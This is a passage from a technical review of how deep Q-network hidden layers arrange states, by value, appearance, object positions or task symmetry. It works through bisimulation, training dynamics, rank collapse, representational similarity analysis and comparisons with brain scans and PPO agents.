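r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′)

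where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and each sum runs over the states s′ in a group C of bisimilar states. The second equation must hold for every such group. In other words, the same action must earn the same reward and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Screen A is bisimilar to a copy of itself with a repainted sky, so even the strictest rung ignores nuisance variables. It is not bisimilar to its mirror image B, because "left" catches the fruit in one and misses it in the other.

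An MDP homomorphism allows the actions to change names. It uses a pair of maps, g for states and h for actions, such that

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), h(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a))

for all states and actions. In Halvagal and colleagues' two-by-two grid, with the start at (0, 0) and the goal at (1, 1), g swaps the two coordinates and h relabels the actions to match, so that "up" becomes "right", for example. The squares (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equivalent under these maps, though not bisimilar, because "right" reaches the goal from (0, 1) and hits a wall from (1, 0). A table of Q-values for the original grid has 16 entries, four for each square. After merging, only eight distinct entries remain.

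A DQN can't give the two squares exactly the same features, because its outputs have a fixed order. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task, the discount factor is 0.9, and walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Then the optimal Q-values are:

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

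Both rows contain the same four numbers in a different order. The values of "right" differ by 0.1, so the two feature vectors must be at least 0.1 / ‖w‖ apart, where w is the readout vector for "right". In a larger maze, all the Q-values of a square 50 steps from the goal would be below 0.01, so its features would have to be much further from those of (0, 1) than the features of (1, 0) have to be. A value network can therefore place symmetric states close together, as Halvagal and colleagues found in a DQN trained on a maze, but it can predict values perfectly without doing so.

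### How an update moves the features

Since many arrangements of the hidden layer give the same predictions, the training process has to determine which one the network reaches. For a single transition, let δ be the prediction error, which is the training target minus Q(s, a). The loss is ½δ², where the ½ only simplifies the algebra. By the chain rule:

∂Loss/∂φ(s) = −δ wₐ

Gradient descent with step size η would therefore add ηδwₐ to the features. The error moves the features only along the readout vector of the action taken, in the vector's direction if the outcome is better than predicted and in the opposite direction if it is worse.

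If each state's features can move freely and the readout stays fixed, training never changes the part of φ(s) at right angles to the readout vectors. Suppose the second state in the two-unit example, with features (1, 5), should have a value of 2. Training moves it to (2, 5), where its prediction is exact. It is now 5.1 from the first state, at (1, 0), and almost all of that distance comes from the second coordinate, which does not affect the predicted value.

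In practice, the readout is also trained, and its gradient is −δφ(s). With a step size of 0.01, the first update to that state would change the readout from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0.05). The readout now depends slightly on the second coordinate, so later errors can change that coordinate too. Features that already differ between states can therefore become part of the prediction. For example, if an object's position predicts reward, the network can learn to read value from it and keep the position in the layer.

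The features of different states also cannot change independently, because all states share the weights of the earlier layers. Let h(s) be the activity that feeds into the last hidden layer in state s. When an update on s changes the weights into that layer, the features of another state s₂ change by an amount roughly proportional to δ h(s) · h(s₂). This change is limited to units that are active in both states, because DQN's hidden units output zero when their total input is negative. The features of states with similar h therefore tend to change together.

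At the start of training, this similarity comes largely from the images, since random weights tend to give similar screens similar representations. The convolutional layers also produce grids that preserve where things are on the screen. Training changes these layers too, but the loss does not directly penalise the network for representing differences in appearance that have no effect on Q.

### What could remove structure from the input

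Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would gradually remove the parts of the features that the outputs don't use. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and prediction errors restore only the weights that the outputs need. If each update shrank an unused part of the features by 0.001%, only 0.7% of it would remain after 500,000 updates.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found an effect of this kind in supervised networks that predict numbers. One network estimated age from photographs of faces, and another estimated speed and steering angle from simulated driving images. In the layers closest to the output, nearly all the variation in the features lay in as many dimensions as there were targets, and the similarities between features closely matched those between targets. In a network with a single value output, the same collapse would put the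 states on a line in order of value, as the common interpretation of DQN suggests.

A DQN has several outputs, but their targets can be nearly the same, as in Wang and colleagues' Seaquest network. Rangamani and Unal found that collapsed networks learn the true dimension of correlated targets, so the features in a collapsed DQN layer might also lie close to a line ordered by V. However, they found that the collapse requires weight decay, which the DQN loss does not include. Their targets were also fixed, whereas a DQN's targets change as it learns.

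Limited capacity could also remove irrelevant structure, because a layer with few units has to drop something. Bellemare and colleagues worked out which features are best when many policies share one representation. They assumed a finite number of states, fewer features than states, and no restriction on how features are assigned to states. For a single policy, its value function V is the only feature needed. To minimise the average squared error over a collection of value functions, the best d features span the collection's first d principal components, the directions in which the value functions vary most.

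The best features depend on which value functions are in the collection. In one example, there is a separate reward for reaching each state and the agent moves at random. The best features are then "proto-value functions", which vary smoothly across the state space and reflect how easily the agent gets from one state to another, rather than the value of any one task. These results describe the best possible features, which a DQN trained by gradient descent may not find. Its last hidden layer also has 512 units for at most 18 outputs, so the number of features isn't obviously a constraint.

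### Theorems about features during training

DQN bootstraps, meaning its training target includes the network's own prediction for the next state. The alternative is to train on Monte Carlo returns, the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect. Lyle and Rowland show that the two methods can leave different information in the value estimates, even if both eventually reach the correct values.

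Suppose the value estimates are stored in a table, with one adjustable value per state, and the policy is fixed. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states. Some patterns of error across the states are eigenvectors of P, meaning that averaging over the next states only multiplies the pattern by a number λ. In continuous time, bootstrapped learning shrinks such an error in proportion to exp(−t(1 − γλ)). With γ = 0.99, a pattern with λ = 0.99 still has 82% of its initial size after 10 units of time, while one with λ = 0.5 has less than 1%. The longest-lasting errors change little from one state to the next, so the estimates reflect how the states connect even when there is no reward. Under Monte Carlo learning, all errors shrink at the same rate, so they don't leave this structure in the estimates.

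When a feature vector for each state and a linear readout learn together, Lyle and Rowland say the result can be complex, with no guarantee that the features capture the structure of the environment. If rewards are rare, the readout weights can shrink towards zero. Because feature updates are proportional to those weights, the features then almost stop changing and would keep whatever structure they had at the time.

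They could prove more for a network with infinitely many value outputs, all predicting the same value through random readout weights that never change. When the variance of those weights falls in proportion to the number of outputs, the features approach

φ(s) = V(s) ε

where ε is a random vector shared by all states. The distance between two states is then exactly proportional to their difference in value. This is the value interpretation in its purest form, and the readout argument explains why it arises. Infinitely many random readout vectors point in every direction, so training can erase the initial features completely. A DQN has at most 18 readout vectors for 512 dimensions, and they also change during training.

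Other versions of the same model predict different features. If each output predicts the value of a different random reward, the features become a random mixture of those value functions and depend on which states tend to follow which, whatever the real reward is. Letting the readout weights learn also changed the features. In a simulation with four connected rooms, 10 features and 20 outputs, one feature first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms, as the theory predicts, but later differed sharply between neighbouring squares.

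Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, analysed the case where features and readout are learned together. They proved that a weighted measure of the value error never increases if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from any state x to any state y as often as from y to x. They call this a very strong assumption, and Space Invaders clearly violates it, since a destroyed ship doesn't reappear until the next level. The error still tended to fall, though not always steadily, in 100 random environments that probably violated the assumption too. However, the theorem only covers how accurate the predictions are, and a layer can predict accurately with many different arrangements of its features.

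Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, get closer to practical training. They study networks with one hidden layer of finite width, which learn from random samples and take just one gradient step before each new set of targets. Their main results are:

- A single informative update to the hidden weights makes the features more aligned with the part of the training target that varies between states.
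- Updating the hidden layer along with the readout lowers the prediction error more than updating the readout alone. The response to the useful signal is 2(d + 1) times as large, where d is the number of inputs, so 22 times as large with ten inputs.
- Imperfect predictions for a later stage of the task can already teach useful features to an earlier stage that has no reward of its own.

To prove this, Li and colleagues had to construct a special family of tasks. The inputs lie on a sphere, rewards and transitions depend on hidden quadratic functions of the inputs, the agent explores at random, and each stage of the task has its own network. The theorems show that value learning adds information about value to the features, but not that it removes the other information, which it would have to do for distances to follow value.

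### Loss of feature rank

The features might also lose dimensions during training without any explicit penalty. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this with the effective rank of the last hidden layer. They computed the singular values of the features for a batch of states. Each singular value measures how far the features extend in one independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the total. For example, if the singular values are 90, 9 and 1, the effective rank is 2.

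When Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs on fixed sets of recorded Atari play, the effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512. Bootstrapping seems to be the cause. On a small grid world, the rank fell even when they reset the network before each round of training. It also fell when they evaluated a fixed policy, but it did not collapse when they trained on Monte Carlo returns.

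They support this with two theorems about simplified networks that learn the value of a fixed policy from fixed data. The first treats each round of training as kernel regression, which predicts by weighting similar examples, and assumes a technical condition on the transitions. Under these assumptions, the matrix that turns rewards into value estimates loses effective rank along an infinite sequence of rounds, though the rank can rise between them. The second theorem shows that, in networks with several purely linear layers, the rank falls when the training targets are close to the previous predictions. Its proof assumes that each round trades accuracy against low rank, so it partly assumes the tendency it is meant to explain.

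A fall to 20 dimensions would discard a lot of structure, but not necessarily the perceptual part. In the grid world, Kumar and colleagues knew the optimal Q, so they could test how well a linear readout recovered it from the features. The error rose as the rank fell, and by the end the network could not predict the optimal Q at all. In Seaquest, the error on the training targets rose too. These errors should not have increased if the loss of rank had removed only information irrelevant to value. Even the collapsed Atari layers had more active dimensions than the 18 that the readout can use.

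Extra dimensions may help an agent whose value estimates keep changing, since its features have to support each new set of estimates. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty that kept the singular values more even, which raised the scores of DQNs trained on recorded play in all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. But the same penalty lowered the median score by 11.5% when DQN collected its own data, so a higher rank is not always better.

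The loss of rank is not always permanent either. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked effective rank on a simplified version of Breakout. The paper's new method kept the rank near its maximum throughout, and the baseline agent reached a similar level after about 40 million steps. Effective rank counts directions without showing what varies along them. Two layers could have the same effective rank even if one arranges states by value and the other arranges the same states by the positions of objects on the screen.

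## Comparing similarity matrices within a trained agent

Researchers can test whether a hidden layer represents value or perceptual features by measuring the distances between many pairs of states in that layer and comparing them with the distances each explanation predicts. The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to compare brain recordings with computational models, whose units have no obvious counterparts in the brain. Unlike t-SNE, RSA takes long distances into account as well as short ones.

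### How the method works

The researcher chooses a set of states, records the layer's activity vector for each, and computes the distance between every two vectors. These distances go into a square table with one row and one column per state. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, the table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, where each state is compared with itself. A thousand states therefore give 499,500 separate distances.

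The choice of distance measure can determine the result. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Correlation distance is 1 minus their correlation, so it compares patterns of activity and ignores their overall strength. In Lyle and Rowland's limit of infinitely many outputs, the features are φ(s) = V(s) ε, so every state has the same pattern and only the strength varies with value. Euclidean distances are then exactly proportional to differences in value, but the correlation distance between any two states of positive value is zero. Halvagal and colleagues, who used RSA to compare learning algorithms, measured the cosine of the angle between vectors after subtracting the average activity. In this example, that measure would show only whether two values lie on the same side of the average.

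Next, the researcher builds a model matrix for each hypothesis, containing the distances it predicts between the same pairs of states. For value, each entry is the difference between two states' values. In the fruit game, it is 0 for the three pairs among screens A, B and C, and 1 for the three pairs that include D. For appearance, the entry could be the distance between the two images. For the best action, it could be 0 if that action is the same in both states and 1 if it differs. *Representational geometry* points out that researchers who compare such matrices don't have to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in another. This means a 512-unit layer can be compared with a single number such as value.

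The researcher then correlates the entries of the layer's matrix with those of each model matrix, often using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

An ordinary significance test would treat the 499,500 distances as independent observations, although they come from only 1,000 states and successive frames of a game are nearly identical. A permutation test avoids this mistake by repeatedly shuffling the states in one data set and recomputing the correlation, which shows how large a correlation can arise by chance. Shuffling single frames would destroy the slow changes in the recording and make chance correlations look too small, so it is better to shuffle blocks of consecutive frames. A significant result shows that the two matrices are related, but not that the hypothesis is right, because value, appearance and object positions usually correlate with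 one another and could all pass the test.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a variant that uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table with one row per state and one column per hidden unit, and let Y be a second table for the same states, taken from another layer or from a hypothesis. After subtracting the mean of each column, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compute

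CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is what one gets by multiplying the two states' dot product in X by their dot product in Y and adding up the results over all pairs. The formula therefore compares two similarity matrices, and its result lies between 0 and 1. According to *System identification of neural systems* (2023), it is equivalent under certain conditions to a "whitened" form of RSA, which corrects for correlations among the distances.

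If Y is a single column of values, CKA measures how far value dominates the layer's variance. Suppose the layer has a variance of 1 along a direction that encodes value and a variance of 9 along a perpendicular direction that encodes sky colour, which is unrelated to value. CKA is then 1 / √(1² + 9²) = 0.11, although a linear probe could read value from the layer perfectly. If the readout ignores the sky direction, shrinking the variance along it to 0.1 would raise CKA to 0.995 without changing any prediction. CKA, like RSA, depends on how a layer's activations are arranged, so two layers that support the same behaviour can have very different scores.

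Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should change when one stretches some directions of a representation more than others. CKA does, though it stays the same if one rotates the whole space or rescales it uniformly. They prove that an index unaffected by any invertible linear change, including uneven stretching, can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are states. With 500 states, such an index could give every 512-unit layer the same score.

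Researchers also use CKA to compare the layers of different agents. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) compared two agents of the same design, one of which maximised reward while the other minimised a quantity called expected free energy. Their representations were very similar, except in the last layer of the critic and in the layers that estimated variance in two other networks. This kind of comparison shows where representations differ, but identifying what a layer encodes requires comparing it with a matrix for each candidate variable. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) compared the layers of a simulated rodent's network with matrices that described its behaviour. The policy layers contained more information about fast movements, whereas the core layers encoded slow features of behaviour better than fast ones.

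### Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders in a scanner

The most detailed comparison of matrices for Atari-playing DQNs comes from a study of the human brain. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people while each played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders for 1.5 hours per game. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They also trained a standard DQN on each game, without any human data, and ran the frames people had seen through the network trained on that game. This gave them the network's hidden activity and the person's brain activity for the same moments.

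For the comparison within the network, they kept one frame in 20 and built matrices for the four hidden layers, the raw pixels, the first 100 principal components of the pixels, and a variational autoencoder trained on the game's images without reward. For Pong, they also labelled each frame with six values: the positions of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in each direction. They left out all pairs of frames from the same day of scanning, so their results can't come from successive frames that resemble each other in every respect, which was a problem with the 2015 Space Invaders map.

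In Pong, the first layer's matrix had a correlation of 0.9 with the pixel matrix. The third and fourth layers had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 with the labelled positions and speeds. The pixels had a correlation of only 0.058 with those labels, probably because the ball covers so little of the screen that moving it barely changes the image. The later layers therefore reflected the objects' positions and movement much more than the pixels did.

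Positions and speeds are state variables, a third option besides appearance and value. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the shortfall could arise because the model matrix gives all six facts equal weight, so a layer that encoded the ball more strongly than the opponent's paddle would match it less well. Value could also explain some of the remaining variation. It could even explain some of the correlation, because the value of a state in Pong depends on the same six facts.

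In Space Invaders, the correlation with the pixels fell from 0.91 in the first layer to −0.16 in the last. Distances in the last layer didn't follow overall pixel similarity, but Cross and colleagues had no labelled features for this game, so it is unclear what the distances did follow. Grouping by value could produce this result, because the 2015 network predicted high values both for full screens and for almost clear ones. A layer organised by value would place these very different images close together. But a layer that encoded only the ships directly above the player's cannon could also have a low correlation with the pixels.

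In Enduro, a driving game, all four layers had very similar matrices. The screen's colours change as the game moves through sun, snow, fog, dusk and night, and the first principal component of the pixels mostly reflects these conditions. Colour may therefore account for much of what the layers have in common. The autoencoder's matrix was moderately similar to those of the DQN's layers in all three games, especially the first three layers, so the structure it shares with the DQN can evidently arise without reward.

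Cross and colleagues had the network's Q-values for every frame but did not include a value matrix in their comparison. The comparison therefore can't show whether value matches the last layer better or worse than object positions do. Adding a value matrix would require a different distance measure for the network's layers, because the correlation distance they used would miss value encoded in the overall strength of activity. They would also have to specify whether they meant the person's value or the DQN's, since the two could go on to earn different scores from the same frame.

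### Controls, nuisance variables and the score filter

Cross and colleagues also compared the network with the brain. In Pong, the matrices of all three brain areas they tested, from early visual to motor and frontal areas, correlated with the labelled positions and speeds in all six people. The matrices of the third and fourth DQN layers also correlated with those of the brain areas. They shuffled the scans in 40-second blocks and counted a correlation as significant only if it exceeded every correlation from the shuffled data.

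In a second test, they used linear regression to predict the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from the DQN's hidden activity. They compared these predictions with those from four controls: the players' hand movements, the principal components of the pixels, the autoencoder, and a DQN trained on one of the other games. The matching DQN predicted brain activity best in five of the six players. The autoencoder and the DQN trained on another game both did better than the pixel components.

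The DQN from another game had the same architecture and was also trained on reward, but never on the game in question. Its advantage over the pixel components suggests that fairly general visual features explain part of the result. The matching DQN's further advantage shows that training on the right game helps, but such training could teach a network to track the ball as well as to predict value. The comparison with the autoencoder doesn't isolate value either. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole image, so encoding a tiny ball accurately barely reduces its error, and a DQN could outperform it just by representing small objects better.

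One analysis did use values, taken from the DQN's output. To remove V, the researchers subtracted the average Q in each state from the Q of each action, then looked for brain activity that followed the higher of the results for moving left and moving right. They found it in motor or premotor areas in all six people for Enduro, five for Pong and three for Space Invaders. This is evidence about how the brain evaluates actions, but not about how the DQN's hidden layers are organised.

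Cross and colleagues also repeated the regression using each of the 64 filters in the DQN's third convolutional layer separately. In Pong, filters that carried more information about the objects' positions and speeds predicted brain activity better. In Enduro, one of the best filters, number 40, responded to cars and the sides of the road. Filter 56, which responded to the score at the bottom of the screen, was among the worst in five of the six people. They note that the score changes when the player earns a reward but doesn't cause the reward.

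But the scoreboard does help to predict value. Once the player has passed enough cars, flags appear on it and the game gives no more reward until the next simulated day. The DQN had learned to predict zero reward when it detected the flags, which made its Q-values useless for those periods. Cross and colleagues therefore pasted the same scoreboard into every Enduro frame before running them through the network. This gave filter 56 an almost constant input, which may be why the filter predicted brain activity so poorly. Filter 56 is hard to classify as either perceptual or value-related. It detects a visual detail, but the network may have learned to detect that detail because it helps to predict reward.

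Cross and colleagues also measured how much information each filter carried about a nuisance variable, which for Enduro was the weather and time of day. This variable had a mutual information of 1.70 with the first principal component of the pixels, close to the maximum possible of 1.81, and zero with the players' left and right moves. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent. Areas in the parietal cortex, which helps to link vision with action, matched the filters that carried less information about this variable, and early visual areas matched those that carried more. Most of the DQN's filters still carried some information about the weather and time of day.

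The nuisance variable chosen for Space Invaders was the number of ships on the screen, which had a mutual information of 1.52 with the first principal component and only 0.07 with the players' moves. The number of ships may matter little for choosing between left and right, but the 2015 network's value predictions depended on it. A layer organised by the best action could discard this number, but a layer organised by value would have to keep at least the part of it that predicts reward. Treating it as a nuisance variable therefore assumes that the representation is used to choose actions and not to predict value.

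### Comparing three DQNs with the brain

Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, compared brain activity with three value-based networks of increasing complexity. They scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro for 35 minutes per game, although one person's Space Invaders data were incomplete. The baseline network was a standard DQN. Ape-X splits its last hidden layer into one stream for the state value, V, and one for the advantages of the actions. SEED has the same split but also has a memory of earlier frames and receives the reward as an input.

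SEED predicted brain activity best in every region the researchers examined. Its lead came mainly from its fourth layer, which follows the memory, while the convolutional layers of the three networks performed about equally well. Ape-X was hardly better than the baseline, even though it scored 470 points per game of Breakout to the baseline's 43. So much better play and a separate stream for V were not enough to improve the match with the brain.

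The memory could explain SEED's advantage, but SEED also had more hidden units and had trained on about 40 billion frames, compared with 60 million for the baseline. Haberland and colleagues acknowledge both as possible confounds. Their controls based on pixels and on the players' movements did worse in almost all visual and motor areas, and the network architecture alone was not enough to predict brain activity. So training matters, but these controls don't separate value from state variables or from the best action.

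Regression also differs from RSA because it can give each hidden unit whatever weight improves the prediction, so it can succeed with information that has little effect on the distances between states. For this reason, Haberland and colleagues recommend RSA as a complementary method that can show how a network or a brain area arranges the information. A companion study, *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025), predicted people's key presses from the three networks' Q-values, which come from the output layer and represent value by design. SEED again did best, with a correlation of 0.48 in Enduro compared with 0.30 for the baseline.

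### Separating value from appearance

A comparison that includes value needs states in which value and appearance vary separately. Imagine four states: a high-value and a low-value state by day, and a high-value and a low-value state by night. Suppose that the distance between two states in a hidden layer is 0.3 × the difference in look + 0.7 × the difference in value, where each difference is either 0 or 1. The six pairs are then:

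| Pair | Look difference | Value difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-high and day-low | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Night-high and night-low | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Day-high and night-high | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Day-low and night-low | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Day-high and night-low | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Day-low and night-high | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Across these pairs, distance has a correlation of 0.90 with the value difference and −0.08 with the look difference. Look has a weight of 0.3, but someone who relied on these correlations would conclude that it plays no part. The correlations are misleading because the two model matrices have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. No two different states share both look and value, so every pair that matches in look differs in value.

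Pairs that differ only in look are 0.3 apart, those that differ only in value are 0.7 apart, and those that differ in both are 1.0 apart. Only one set of weights fits all three distances, so a regression that includes both differences recovers the weights exactly.

More states would also reduce the problem. With ten states of each kind, the correlation between the two model matrices would shrink to −0.03, and look's correlation with distance would rise to 0.37. Vision researchers already use crossed designs like this. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* combined four levels each of contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation into 256 images, and the correlations between its four model matrices were all within 0.01 of zero.

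Distances in a real layer may not add up as they do in this example. If appearance and value vary along perpendicular directions, the squared distances add up, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the regression should use squared distances. The values should come from the rewards the agent goes on to collect rather than the network's own predictions, because the readout computes those predictions from the same layer.

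Now suppose that the agent visits only the day-high and night-low states, perhaps because it can earn rewards only by day. Every pair of these states either matches in both look and value or differs in both, so the two model matrices are identical, however many states a researcher records. Weights of 0.3 for look and 0.7 for value would fit the distances perfectly, but so would 0.7 and 0.3, or 0 and 1. No analysis of these states can therefore separate the two explanations.

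In that case, the researcher has to find or create states in which appearance and value are not linked, for example by editing images or restarting the game from chosen positions. Enduro may already provide some, because similar traffic occurs by day and by night. One could compare pairs of frames that differ in weather but have similar future reward against pairs that share the same weather but differ in future reward. To test value against object positions too, one would need frames in which the cars are in different places but the future reward is the same.

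### A value matrix in a small gridworld

*Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek, 2021) included a value matrix in its study of DQNs in a three-by-three grid. The agent could move forward or rotate, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Its input contained its position and orientation, plus an irrelevant feature set at random to one of five levels. This feature was therefore independent of value, as in a crossed design.

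The grid was small enough for the optimal Q-values to be known, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the network's predictions. They defined the value difference between two states as the largest difference in their optimal Q-values for any one action. They then correlated these differences with the Euclidean distances between the states' hidden-layer activations.

In a network with 50 hidden units, the correlation approached 1 by the time the agent had settled on the best policy. At first, the layer mainly separated states by immediate reward. Its distances then became more similar to a bisimulation metric, a graded version of bisimulation, but this similarity declined as they came to follow the optimal Q-values. This is direct evidence that distances in a DQN's hidden layer can follow value.

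The set-up made grouping by value easier than it would be in an Atari game. Each combination of position and orientation had its own input number, so the network did not receive an image. Apart from the irrelevant feature, all states were equally different from one another, so neighbouring squares had no visual similarity for the hidden layer to preserve. The grid also had only one reward, and value rose as the agent got closer to it. A layer that ordered states by the number of steps to the goal would therefore look much the same as one that ordered them by value.

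Albers and colleagues also found a weak tendency for wider layers to be less organised by value. Among networks large enough to learn the best policy, the correlation between layer width and the final match with value was −0.20. They explain that a narrow layer has to group states by value for the readout to be accurate, whereas a wide layer can predict the same values without grouping states this way. This agrees with the argument that a linear readout leaves many of a wide layer's dimensions unconstrained.

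Large hidden layers also ended up less organised by value when the irrelevant feature ranged from 0 to 4 instead of from 0 to 1. With the larger range and only ten hidden units, the final correlation between the layer's distances and the bisimulation metric was just 0.11, because the layer still separated states by the irrelevant feature. Adding a loss that trained the distances to match the metric raised the correlation to 0.98. A standard DQN has no such loss, its last hidden layer has 512 units, and in a game like Enduro the changing light accounts for much of the variation in its input. That layer may therefore be much less organised by value than the small networks in the grid were.

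## Comparing agents trained on different objectives

If learning to predict value makes a network group states by value, a network of the same design that learns something else should group them differently. To test this, researchers train agents with the same network, input and task but different objectives, then compare their features for the same states. Structure that comes from the images or the network's design should appear in every agent, so differences between them should come from the objective.

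Changing the objective tends to change other things too. An agent's policy determines which states it visits, so agents with different objectives usually train on different data. They may also make different numbers of updates. Even two runs of the same algorithm learn somewhat different features if they start from different random weights, so a difference between objectives means little unless it is larger than the difference between such runs.

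### DQN and PPO in the same maze

Halvagal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent on a simulated version of a labyrinth that biologists had used to study navigation in mice. The route to the goal involves six choices between two corridors. The agent receives an image of the maze from above, can move in four directions, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Both agents used the same network design, with 128 units in each fully connected layer, except for the outputs. The DQN produced a Q-value for each action, while PPO produced a policy and a value from shared hidden layers.

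Once both agents solved the maze consistently, the researchers recorded each layer's activity for every state and computed the cosine similarity between the activity for each pair of states. They worked out from the maze which pairs were MDP-equivalent and which shared a best action. They compared the average similarity within each group with the average over all pairs, before and after training.

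In the trained DQN, MDP-equivalent states had very similar features, while states with the same best action were only slightly more similar than average. In PPO, the reverse was true. The features showed neither pattern before training, so the images and the architecture can't explain the difference. Each pattern emerged before the agent's performance peaked.

The two groupings overlap, so one could be a side effect of the other. At first sight, grouping by action seems hard to mistake for grouping by symmetry, because so few of the pairs that share a best action are MDP-equivalent. To check, suppose that a network gives a similarity of 1 to the pairs it groups together and 0 to all others. Each average is then the share of those pairs that the network groups together:

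| The network groups states by | Average over all pairs | Average over MDP-equivalent pairs | Average over pairs with the same best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry only | 0.024 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Best action only | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1 |

A network organised only by action would also appear to group states by symmetry, because 0.62 is well above 0.30, but one organised only by symmetry would show almost no grouping by action, because 0.05 is barely above 0.024. Grouping by action can't explain the DQN's result, since its features showed little of it. PPO's result is more puzzling, because its MDP-equivalent pairs were no more similar than average, although grouping by action alone should have made them more similar. Its features must also contain something that separates equivalent states, perhaps their location in the maze.

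PPO still grouped states by action even in the critic's own part of the network, and its critic estimated value less accurately than the DQN did. Training a network to predict value is therefore not enough to make it group equivalent states when the same layers also have to support a policy.

DQN and PPO differ in the data they train on as well as in their objectives. DQN trains on stored experience from older versions of its policy, while PPO trains only on fresh experience. To separate the two factors, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which predicts value as DQN does but learns from fresh experience as PPO does. Deep SARSA's features grouped MDP-equivalent states, as DQN's did, so this kind of grouping does not require stored experience.

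The SARSA test used a smaller maze with four levels of choices, and the agents started from random positions. The researchers also gave SARSA extra reward based on its distance from the goal, because it learned slowly otherwise. MDP-equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so this reward gave SARSA direct feedback about a property they share. A SARSA agent trained on the original reward would be a stricter control.

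The optimiser may also have contributed. Both agents in the main experiment used AdamW, which includes weight decay, and weight decay can remove structure that the outputs don't need. A standard DQN doesn't use weight decay, so the features of an Atari DQN could retain more differences between equivalent states than those of this maze DQN did.

### Equal value or equal place in the task

Value and symmetry coincide in this maze because it has a single reward and MDP-equivalent states are always equally far from the goal. The experiment therefore separates value from the best action much better than it separates value from the task's structure.

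A simplified maze shows how one could separate value from task structure. Suppose all corridors are equally long, every junction splits in two, and the goal is six corridors from the start. An agent that takes the wrong corridor at the first junction and stops at the next one is seven corridors from the goal, one back and six forward. An agent that chooses correctly once, then goes wrong and continues for a second corridor, is also seven corridors away, two back and five forward. The two positions have the same value, and in both the agent should turn round. But the first has five more levels of corridor beyond it and the second has only three, so no symmetry of the maze maps one onto the other. A layer organised by value would give the two positions similar features, while a layer organised by the structure of the task would give them different ones.

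Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, allows a different test because a state and its mirror image have the same value but need opposite actions. Halvagal and colleagues compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Only the DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs, but both agents strongly grouped states by action. A value-based agent can therefore organise its features by action as well as by value, at least when its input is four numbers instead of an image.

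For Pong, the researchers used pretrained agents from a public library and flipped the game screens vertically. The DQN's features were only slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random pairs, and no more similar than average for states where it chose the same action. PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers, most clearly in the actor's output layers. The researchers suggest that convolutional layers may be poor at capturing a symmetry of the whole screen because each unit receives only a small patch. They also note that mirror symmetry may be only one of many symmetries in the game. The effect that supports value or task structure is therefore weakest in Pong, the task most like those behind the original claim about DQN.

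Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that had not been trained on the maze, was also given a text description of a smaller maze. Its hidden activity grouped states by best action for all six ways of describing the maze. MDP-equivalent states were clearly closer together than other states at the same depth only when the description drew the maze as a tree. Grouping by action therefore doesn't require policy-gradient training on the task, and the form of the input can determine whether grouping by symmetry appears.

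### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN's features capture symmetry and PPO's capture actions, DQN's might be more useful in a new game with a similar symmetry but different controls. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then replaced their output layers and continued training them on another game. They compared the final scores with those of agents trained only on the second game, using three random seeds for each combination. Breakout and Space Invaders are roughly symmetric from left to right, while Pong is symmetric from top to bottom.

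| First game | Second game | Direction of symmetry | DQN: change in score | PPO: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Breakout | Same | +1.30 | −0.07 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | Same | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Pong | Breakout | Different | +0.75 | −0.41 |
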